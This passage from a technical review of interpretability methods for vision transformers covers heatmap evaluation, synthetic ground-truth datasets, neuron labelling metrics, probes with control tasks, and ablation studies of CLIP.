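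The type of pretraining made a large difference to the hit rate, but no type was best throughout. For colon polyps, attention's hit rate was 0.36 after pretraining with labels and 0.96 after MAE, although both models classified more than 99% of the images correctly. For the oesophagus, the model with the highest hit rate (0.98) was the least accurate, at 69% compared with about 85% for the others. Chung and colleagues note that the boxes in this dataset are often large, which raises every method's hit rate, and they recommend using exact outlines in future work. They don't report how often a random point would land in each set of boxes.

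Such a study cannot settle whether low overlap means that the maps missed the evidence or that the models used something other than the outlined object. The breast tumour results show this most clearly, because no method had an IoU above 0.08, yet the models classified 75% to 80% of the images correctly. Chung and colleagues, citing Baniecki and colleagues, warn that agreement with experts can also be misleading if a model relies on a spurious cue.

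Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) avoided marked regions for this reason in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*. They used the faithfulness correlation on a ViT that classifies chest X-rays, with 300 test images. The relevance method averaged 0.16, attention rollout 0.10 and LIME 0.07. But they took the absolute value of rollout's correlations because rollout does not depend on the class, so even correlations scattered around zero would have a positive average. Rollout's average of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.08, is about what such scatter would produce, so it is hardly evidence that rollout was faithful.

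### Synthetic birds with removable parts

A localisation score can be interpreted as evidence of faithfulness only if we know what the model used. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that make a label correct, and the features that influence the model's prediction. A claim that a model relied on a region needs the second kind, and an outline of the object provides at best the first.

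Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset, *FunnyBirds*, from which one can estimate the second kind. It contains computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the software can render the same bird in the same scene without any one of them. For part j, the importance is

importance(j) = f(x) − f(x without part j)

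where f is the model's score for the species. This is a deletion test in which a bird without a beak replaces the grey square. Hesse and colleagues also removed parts from the birds in half of the training images, so such birds were familiar to the model. When the remaining parts fitted several species, the training labels counted all of them as correct.

Three of their tests are especially useful for comparing maps. The preservation test keeps only the parts that the map marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The ranking test adds up the map over each part and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the true importances. The class test makes maps for two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checks whether each map favours the right pair, which a random map would do half the time.

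Hesse and colleagues ran the tests on a ViT-B/16 that classified 98% of the birds correctly. The ranking column shows their 0-to-1 scores converted back to ordinary correlations.

| Map | Preservation | Ranking of parts | Class test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.80 | 0.52 | – |
| Relevance method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
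| RISE (random masking) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Rollout ranked the parts about as well as the relevance method and better than Grad-CAM. On ImageNet-S, however, Grad-CAM found the object and rollout did little better than chance. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the reversal suggests that finding an object and ranking the evidence within it are separate abilities. Rollout gives the same map for every species, so the class test doesn't apply to it, and Grad-CAM did no better than chance on that test.

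No map ranked the parts very well. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a single heatmap may simplify the model too much, but some of the error may also come from measuring importance by removing one part at a time. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are used as species, so several parts can each be enough to narrow down the species. Removing one of them may barely change the score even if the model uses it, as with the two "piano" labels on the mug.

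Small differences in the table are also unreliable. When Hesse and colleagues trained the ViT a second time, the preservation scores of two gradient methods changed by 0.11 and 0.12, nearly the size of the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM.

### Models trained on a planted shortcut

Another way to control the answer is to train the model to use a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple version, in which one adds a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every training image of a car and to no image of a cat, so that the model can learn to answer "car" whenever the square is present. One then counts how often the heatmap's peak falls inside those 25 pixels, both for this model and for one trained without the square. The second model is needed as a control because a method that often highlights corners would otherwise appear to detect the shortcut.

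Planting a shortcut does not guarantee that the model learns it. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises this objection to all ground truth that comes from a dataset. If the model learned something else, a map that misses the planted cue may be correct. Testing the model's behaviour first addresses this problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a patch on a growing share of training images and checked whether the model misclassified photographs of ships with the patch as dogs. As the patch became more common in training, more of the most salient 10% of pixels fell inside it.

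A planted shortcut could also expose an error in heatmaps that come from a second, trained network, such as ViT Shapley's. Suppose this network is trained to explain the classifier that never saw the white square, and a researcher then uses it on the classifier that relies on the square. Its maps may still highlight the car. A comparison with object outlines would not reveal this error, because a map that highlights the car would score well.

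### How far the results carry over to photographs

Passing a planted test shows that a method can find a cue of that kind in that model. A white square is small and stays in one place, so a heatmap can display it easily. A real shortcut may be a texture or colour cast spread over the whole image, or it may overlap with the object, and then no small region is the right answer. Planted tests are therefore more informative when a method fails, because a method that misses a white square that has been shown to control the prediction gives us little reason to trust it with subtler cues.

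Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures in FunnyBirds, and their results hardly changed, apparently because the models learned to ignore the additions. In the ViT they tested, removing a background object never lowered the species score by as much as 5%. But classifiers trained on photographs often use the background and have not learned to cope with missing parts. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on natural images as well.

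The grid pointing game is a compromise that uses real photographs. *How to Probe* (2025) describes it as pasting several photographs into a grid and measuring what share of the positive attribution falls in the cell that belongs to the class in question. Each photograph's background is in the same cell as its object, so a faithful map can still score well if the model recognises ships by the water. With four photographs of different classes, a map that ignores the class must average exactly 0.25 across those classes, because its shares of the four cells add up to one. Rollout and raw attention ignore the class, so they cannot exceed this average. The drawback is that a grid of photographs is an unusual image, and a ViT can mix information between the cells.

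*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests for that mixing in ordinary photographs of birds, cars and other objects. It replaces the pixels of one part with the mean colour and measures how much of the part's evidence the model still assigns to that part. Evidence that came from the part should disappear. Any that remains must have come from elsewhere in the image or from the masked shape, so a heatmap that places it on the part marks the wrong region.

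## Testing what a neuron or feature responds to

The claim "this neuron detects fur" implies that the neuron will be active on images that contain fur and inactive on images that don't. Heatmaps cannot test this, because each one explains only a single image. A researcher has to record the neuron's activity on many images, including those on which it is barely active, and check which ones contain fur.

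### From top images to text labels

The oldest way to label a unit (a neuron, an SAE feature or any other part whose activation is a single number) is to look at the images on which it is most active and name what they share. But as Gu and colleagues pointed out, these images cannot separate properties that usually occur together. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) give the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose top images would probably show whole birds. The top images also leave out the rest of the unit's responses, so they would not reveal that it was inactive on most birds, or moderately active on thousands of images without birds.

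Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection of top images with a calculation on labelled data. They merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. For each unit of a convolutional network, the method takes four steps:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
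2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked area and the area of each concept, added up over the whole dataset.
4. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

The last threshold is lenient. If a unit's marked area is the same size as the concept's, an 8% overlap is enough to pass.

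To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most activated each unit of a scene classifier and asked whether the label described most of them. They counted only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few suitable names for simple patterns. The method can only assign labels from Broden's list, so it gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

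Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts match individual units better than they match mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserves the layer's information, and a network that undoes it in the next step makes identical predictions. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so training had aligned concepts with individual units in this network. The result may not carry over to the coordinates of a ViT's residual stream, because one can rotate them without changing the model. A ViT's MLP neurons are more like the units in this test, since the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

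Later methods did not need outlines. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. MILAN trains a small network to write a description of a unit's top images. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a unit's activity with words from a list. In MAIA, a language model examines top images and can generate or edit images to test possible explanations. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits the weights to the unit's whole range of activity.

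### An activation vector, a concept vector and a metric

With so many sources of labels, researchers need a common way to score them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that 19 earlier evaluations have the same structure, which they call NeuronEval. Each evaluation compares two lists of numbers over the same images:

- The activation vector a contains the unit's activation on each image.
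- The concept vector c records whether each image contains the labelled concept. The entries may come from a labelled dataset, from human raters or from another model.

A metric s(a, c) then turns the two lists into one score. The choice of metric matters a great deal, as their example of a "pets" neuron shows. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for "animal" has a 1 for every image. Three common metrics are

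recall = active images with the concept / active images

precision = active images with the concept / images with the concept

IoU = active images with the concept / images that are active, have the concept or both

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it does not penalise a label that is too general. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it does not penalise one that is too specific. Only IoU singles out "pet". When researchers show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits, they are measuring recall alone, and a vague label can get full marks. (Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept and swap the names "precision" and "recall".)

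#### Two sanity checks for metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any metric should pass. Both start from a unit and its correct concept vector c. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the 1s in c to 0, to imitate a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until their number doubles, to imitate a label that is too general. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

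| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Fail mainly the missing-labels test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Fail mainly the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top and random images |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation, rank correlation on top and random images |
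| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and "inverse" means that the activation and the concept swap roles in the formula. Only 5 of the 18 metrics clearly pass.

Most failures occur because units activate rarely and concepts appear in few images. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 100,000 images and its label fits exactly those 50. If the label also fit 50 images on which the neuron is inactive, IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy would fall only from 1 to 0.9995, because the label would still match the neuron's activity on almost every image. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so this problem affects them especially.

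Ordinary correlation passes the test, but a popular shortcut for computing it fails. To save money, researchers often compute it on a sample that is half the unit's top images and half random images. In the example, 25 random images would almost never include one of the 50 wrong ones, so the score would stay the same.

Oikarinen and colleagues then compared the metrics on units with known concepts, such as the final-layer neurons of a classifier, each of which stands for one class. They measured how well each metric separated correct labels from wrong ones, where a perfect metric scores 1 and random guessing scores close to 0. Correlation scored highest (0.88), ahead of cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (0.81 each). Recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity also has the drawback that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score. Correlation therefore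 seems the best default, although passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement.

The framework needs one number per unit and input. An attention head outputs a vector, so text labels for heads require other methods.

### How well labels fit the neurons of a ViT

In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues applied the correlation metric to neurons in the last MLP block of a ViT-B/16, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Paying three people to check every image would cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and label. The researchers instead chose 90 images per pair, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, judging by the neuron's activity and an automatic estimate of the concept's presence. They then reweighted the answers to correct for this choice. With two raters per image, this cost $0.72 per pair.

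Mistakes by raters remain a serious problem for rare concepts. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false sightings. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images contain the concept and two raters both report it, the probability that it is really there is only

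0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

The table gives the average correlation between a neuron's activity and its label. In the automatic version, the image-text model SigLIP estimated which images contained the concept. The human version covers 100 random neurons and the five best methods, and assumes the same 1% for every concept.

| Source of the label | Judged by SigLIP | Judged by people |
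|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| INVERT (best match among class labels) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (language model) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Network Dissection | 0.03 | – |
| MILAN | 0.02 | – |

Even the best labels describe these neurons poorly. A correlation of 0.15 means that the presence of the named concept accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Noisy ratings probably explain part of this low correlation. When the researchers used SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities, the best correlation rose to 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Allowing several concepts per neuron raised the best automatic score from 0.30 to 0.35.

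Methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that their labels are too specific because these methods focus on the top images. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain, because in the human column it is only slightly larger than the statistical error. SigLIP also supplied the concepts for the winning labels, which may have helped them in the automatic column.

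The comparison is unfair to Network Dissection and MILAN, which take an activation map as input. In the last layer, only the class token affects the prediction, so the researchers had to copy its single activation to every position. In earlier layers, the patch tokens provide a map, but comparing it with object outlines assumes that activity at a patch reflects what is in that patch.

### Whether people can predict a unit's activity

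A unit may respond consistently to something that has no short name. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tested people's understanding of units without any text. In each trial, a person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The person then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units in nine models, including a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B. In the ViTs, the units came from the MLP blocks. Thirty people saw each unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

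People were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. Units were not easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more images. The ViTs and ConvNeXt did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest design, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. In the CLIP ViT, units in later layers were easier to predict than units in earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the ViT trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test the much larger ViTs that already existed, including one with 22 billion parameters, but thought it unlikely that these would change the result.

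The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were also among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two ResNets, the researchers repeated the experiment with new images from around the 99th percentile of activity. Performance dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. About 12,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images lie above the 99th percentile. Nine top images evidently don't describe a unit well even within its most active 1%. Units that were easy to predict in the first version did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

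### Monosemanticity scores for SAE features

Human experiments are too expensive for the tens of thousands of features in an SAE. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), most studies of SAEs in ViTs have relied on pictures of features from late layers. Several groups have since proposed automatic measures. For example, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they show several distinct themes.

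The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Let aₙ be the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between images n and m according to a separate network, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by activation:

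MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koala photographs and 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08) = 0.75. If the activation on the ruler were 0.9, the score would fall to 0.36.

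Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token of a CLIP ViT-L. In every layer they tested, the highest-scoring original neuron scored 0.01, while the highest-scoring SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Comparing maximum scores favours wide dictionaries, which have more chances to contain one extreme feature, so the full distribution is better evidence. In an SAE with as many features as the layer has neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons. Sparser SAEs had higher scores but reconstructed the original activations less accurately. With at most one active feature per image, the SAE explained 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for 50 active features.

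To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, close to guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Large differences in the score therefore match what people see, but small ones probably mean little.

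The human check used only top images so, like recall, it does not show whether the feature also responds to anything else. A high score does not confirm any particular name for the feature. A low score does not necessarily mean that a feature responds to several things, either. One that responded to writing on mugs, shop signs and book covers might score low because DINOv2 treats those photographs as dissimilar.

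### Scoring labels with a language model

Another approach tests whether a label allows someone to predict a feature's activity, with a language model in the role of that person. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual process for language models: one model writes an explanation of each feature, a model uses the explanation to make predictions, and the researchers average the results. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this process to images as follows:

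1. Take the ten images on which a feature is most active, divide each into a grid of 16 cells, and have a captioning model describe every cell.
2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of these images, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give it this answer with the captions of the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
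4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues applied the test to SAEs trained on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the images. In one configuration, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the cells contained. The researchers also gave 16 people the same task for two features, which responded to branches and water. Their scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, but the 95% interval is wide (0.13 to 0.87) because the comparison used only 14 images.

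The shuffling test does not show that the explanation helped. If some captions keep mentioning water, a language model might predict high activity for those captions without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the structure of evaluation data can inflate scores of this kind for language models. Giving the model another feature's explanation would be a more direct control. Mixing top and random images also raises the extra-labels problem, though perhaps less severely here because even the top images contain inactive cells.

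Across their SAEs, Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between this score and the monosemanticity score. Neither score correlated strongly with standard measures such as reconstruction quality. The monosemanticity scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.11, much lower than those Pach and colleagues reported. The gap may come from training on patch tokens instead of whole-image vectors, or from the formula. The equation Pach and colleagues printed divides by the number of image pairs, but their scores close to 1 fit only division by the total weight. Dividing by the number of pairs gives any rarely active feature a score near zero, however similar its images are.

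The two scores measure different things, so anyone who claims that SAE features are "interpretable" should say which score they used. A low prediction score is ambiguous because the captions may leave out the texture or shape the feature responds to.

### Linear probes and control tasks

A property may be present in a layer even if no single unit responds to it. To find it, researchers train a probe on the layer's activations. For a yes-or-no property such as "this image contains writing", a linear probe computes

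p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on labelled images, and the researcher measures accuracy on new ones.

High accuracy may come from the probe rather than the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input. An early layer of a ViT still contains most of the information in the photograph, so a large probe could itself learn to recognise writing.

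Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with control tasks. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

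| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one does almost as well on random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

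*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks are wrong to assume the representation cannot contain the random labels. The labels depend on the word, and the representation usually contains the word, so a probe can partly extract them. The paper's own probe reached 74% on a control task, although other evidence suggested that it was highly selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of extracting information already in the representation.

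Image patches, unlike words, rarely repeat exactly, so position is a more useful basis for a ViT control than a random label for each patch. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a probe for sky could score well on patch tokens by reading only where each patch is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among examples at the same position. For a ViT, one would shuffle the "sky" labels between photographs, separately for each patch position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use position but not content, so the difference between its score and the real probe's measures what content adds. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a similar control on sequence models stayed at the level that position alone predicts, which was 50% for one task, while the real probes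 reached almost 100%.

Another safeguard is to use the same type of probe on different tokens and compare the results. Darcet and colleagues found that probes predicted position more accurately from ordinary tokens than from high-norm ones. Because they used the same type of probe on both, its capacity could not easily explain the difference.

### Information that the model does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect writing with perfect accuracy in the last layer's output patch tokens, even though a ViT that predicts from the class token doesn't use them.

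The same can happen to a single direction in the middle of the network. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ for evidence of a mug and h₂ for the presence of writing, and the rest of the network depends only on 3h₁. A probe can read h₂ perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output. A trained network may well contain unused information like this, because residual connections carry information forward by default and training does not necessarily remove it. A failed linear probe also doesn't show that the network ignores a property, since the network may use it in a form that no linear probe can read.

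Labels for units have the same limit. Oikarinen and colleagues' framework covers only explanations of what makes a unit active, not of how the unit affects the model's output.

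## Removing, averaging or amplifying a component

Labels and probes describe a component while the model runs normally. To find out whether the model uses the component, researchers change it and measure the effect on the output. They can remove its contribution (ablation), or strengthen or weaken it (steering). An attention head always outputs some vector, so ablating it means replacing that vector with another, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

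### What to put in a component's place

Suppose that a head adds 7 to a class score on images with writing and 5 on images without, and that half of all images contain writing. The table shows how the three common kinds of ablation affect the class score for an image with writing.

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Question it answers | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing at all? | 7 |
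| Mean | Its average over many images | What happens if the head's output no longer depends on the image? | 1 |
| Resample | Its output on another image, chosen at random | What happens if the head carries information about the wrong image? | 0 or 2 |

Only 2 of the 7 points depend on writing. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers may need on every image, so a head that mostly supplies a constant can look important for reading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Mean ablation keeps the constant but sets the output to 6, a value the head never produces in the intact model. Resample ablation always uses a real output, but that output may contradict what the other heads have extracted from the image.

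Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing adds information that is wrong, or that conflicts with the model's other activations. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they use the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

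Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants.

Li and Janson tested this on sentences in which the language model GPT-2 has to supply the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods therefore came from a bad replacement. The proportions may well differ in a ViT, but a result that appears only with zero ablation is suspect.

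### Direct effects, total effects and redundancy

A head can affect the final vector both directly and through later layers. To measure the direct effect, a researcher lets the model run normally and then replaces only the head's term in the final sum. To measure the total effect, the researcher replaces the head's output during the run and lets all later layers recompute.

The two can differ completely. For the mug labelled "piano", let the margin be CLIP's score for "piano" minus its score for "mug", so CLIP answers "piano" when the margin is positive. Everything except heads A and B contributes −2 to the margin. In one possible model, A and B each add 3. In another, A adds 3 and B is a backup in a later layer that adds 3 only when A's signal is missing.

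| Margin | Both heads intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both contribute | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| B is a backup for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In both models, CLIP answers "piano" until both heads are removed, so someone who removes one head at a time and counts changed answers will conclude that neither matters. If both heads contribute, the mistake shows up in the margin, which falls from 4 to 1 when one head is removed. If one head is a backup, even the margin stays the same, so head A has a total effect of zero despite a direct effect of 3.

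Backup of this kind occurs in real networks. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed three heads that GPT-2 uses to supply a name and measured how the later heads changed. Two heads that normally hold the name's score down accounted for 39% of the recovery, because they suppressed the name less once the three removed heads no longer promoted it.

Redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested vision-language models on images that conflict with general knowledge, and removed the heads that promote the answer expected from general knowledge. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 such heads, and for 85.5% of the answers that changed when all of them were removed, removing any one alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Single removals still shifted the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, as in the model where both heads contribute. *SHViT* (2024) removed heads from a small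 DeiT and found many redundant ones in the later layers, while removing heads in the early layers reduced accuracy more.

It is also easy to blame redundancy when a prediction fails. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched a ViT-Base for heads with unusually concentrated attention. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head attended more than twice as strongly to the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, as to the lungs. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 on those 123 images and did not change on the others.

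They then set this head to zero in a ViT fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images on which the head attended to the corner and for 5.2% of the rest. Removing two more heads with focused attention raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model spreads the information about the text over many heads. But the results are equally consistent with a classifier that ignores the text. The painted-over X-rays can be used to test this. If the diagnosis stays the same without the text, the text has no effect on it that could be attributed to any head.

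### The decomposition of CLIP

The most influential ablation study of CLIP measures direct effects. It relies on the split of the image vector into shares mentioned earlier, which Gandelsman and colleagues write as a sum:

image vector = P z₀ + Σ P(attention output of each layer) + Σ P(MLP output of each layer)

Here P is the projection into the space that images and texts share, z₀ is the class token's starting vector, and all outputs are taken at the class token. Each attention output is a sum over heads and tokens, with terms P α W z. These terms can be added up by layer, head or patch, and any total can be compared with a sentence's embedding. The final normalisation is not linear, but for a given image it only rescales and shifts the vector, so the researchers compute the scale during the run and absorb it into P.

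The first experiment used mean ablation to find out which terms matter in three versions of OpenCLIP. The table shows ImageNet accuracy before and after replacing the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages.

| ImageNet accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.22% | 75.25% | 77.95% |
| Direct MLP contributions averaged | 67.04% | 74.12% | 76.30% |

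Averaging the attention layers made little difference either, until the researchers reached the last four.

In this test, the MLP blocks still supplied every later layer with their normal output, so the result doesn't show that CLIP hardly needs them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, report that setting a single MLP block's output to zero during the run sharply increased the loss in another CLIP model, ViT-B/32. The loss rose from 3.4 to 16.3 for the second block, and to between 4.3 and 6.2 for the other five blocks in the first half of the network. Using zeros probably exaggerates the damage, but the MLP blocks clearly have a large effect through the layers that follow them.

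#### Labelling heads with TextSpan

To describe a head in words, Gandelsman and colleagues compared its contributions with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from the head's contributions on many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them general image descriptions written by ChatGPT:

1. Project each sentence's vector onto the space that the head's contributions span.
2. Take the inner product of every sentence with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose products vary most across images.
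3. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough sentences.

Suppose a head's contributions on four images are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the pool contains "letter V" at (1, 0), "letter F" at (0.8, 0.6) and "red" at (0, 1). The variances are 4, 2.92 and 1, so TextSpan chooses "letter V" first. After it subtracts that direction, "letter F" becomes (0, 0.6) with a variance of 0.36, while "red" still has a variance of 1, so TextSpan chooses "red" next. A sentence that mostly repeats an earlier one therefore drops down the list. The top five sentences for the head labelled "Letters" in ViT-L all name single letters, which suggests the head's output varies in several letter-related directions.

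Other heads in ViT-L received sentences about colours, shapes, numbers of objects or places. Many heads received sentences with no common theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some of these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack sentences that describe them, or that some heads make sense only when considered together.

As a check, they replaced the contribution of each of the 64 heads in the last four layers with its projection onto 60 sentences, and averaged everything else. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because each head in ViT-L works with only 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of them. Comparing different pools is more informative. At every number of directions tested, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random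 vectors. The pool also affects which labels appear. After a first round, they asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, including colours and letters.

Summing the terms by patch instead of by head gives a heatmap for any sentence. On ImageNet photographs with object outlines, this map classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 69.2% for the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, 65.7% for raw attention and 60.6% for rollout. These scores measure only localisation, but one would expect a map that includes the transformed values and the class to beat raw attention.

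#### Removing the location heads

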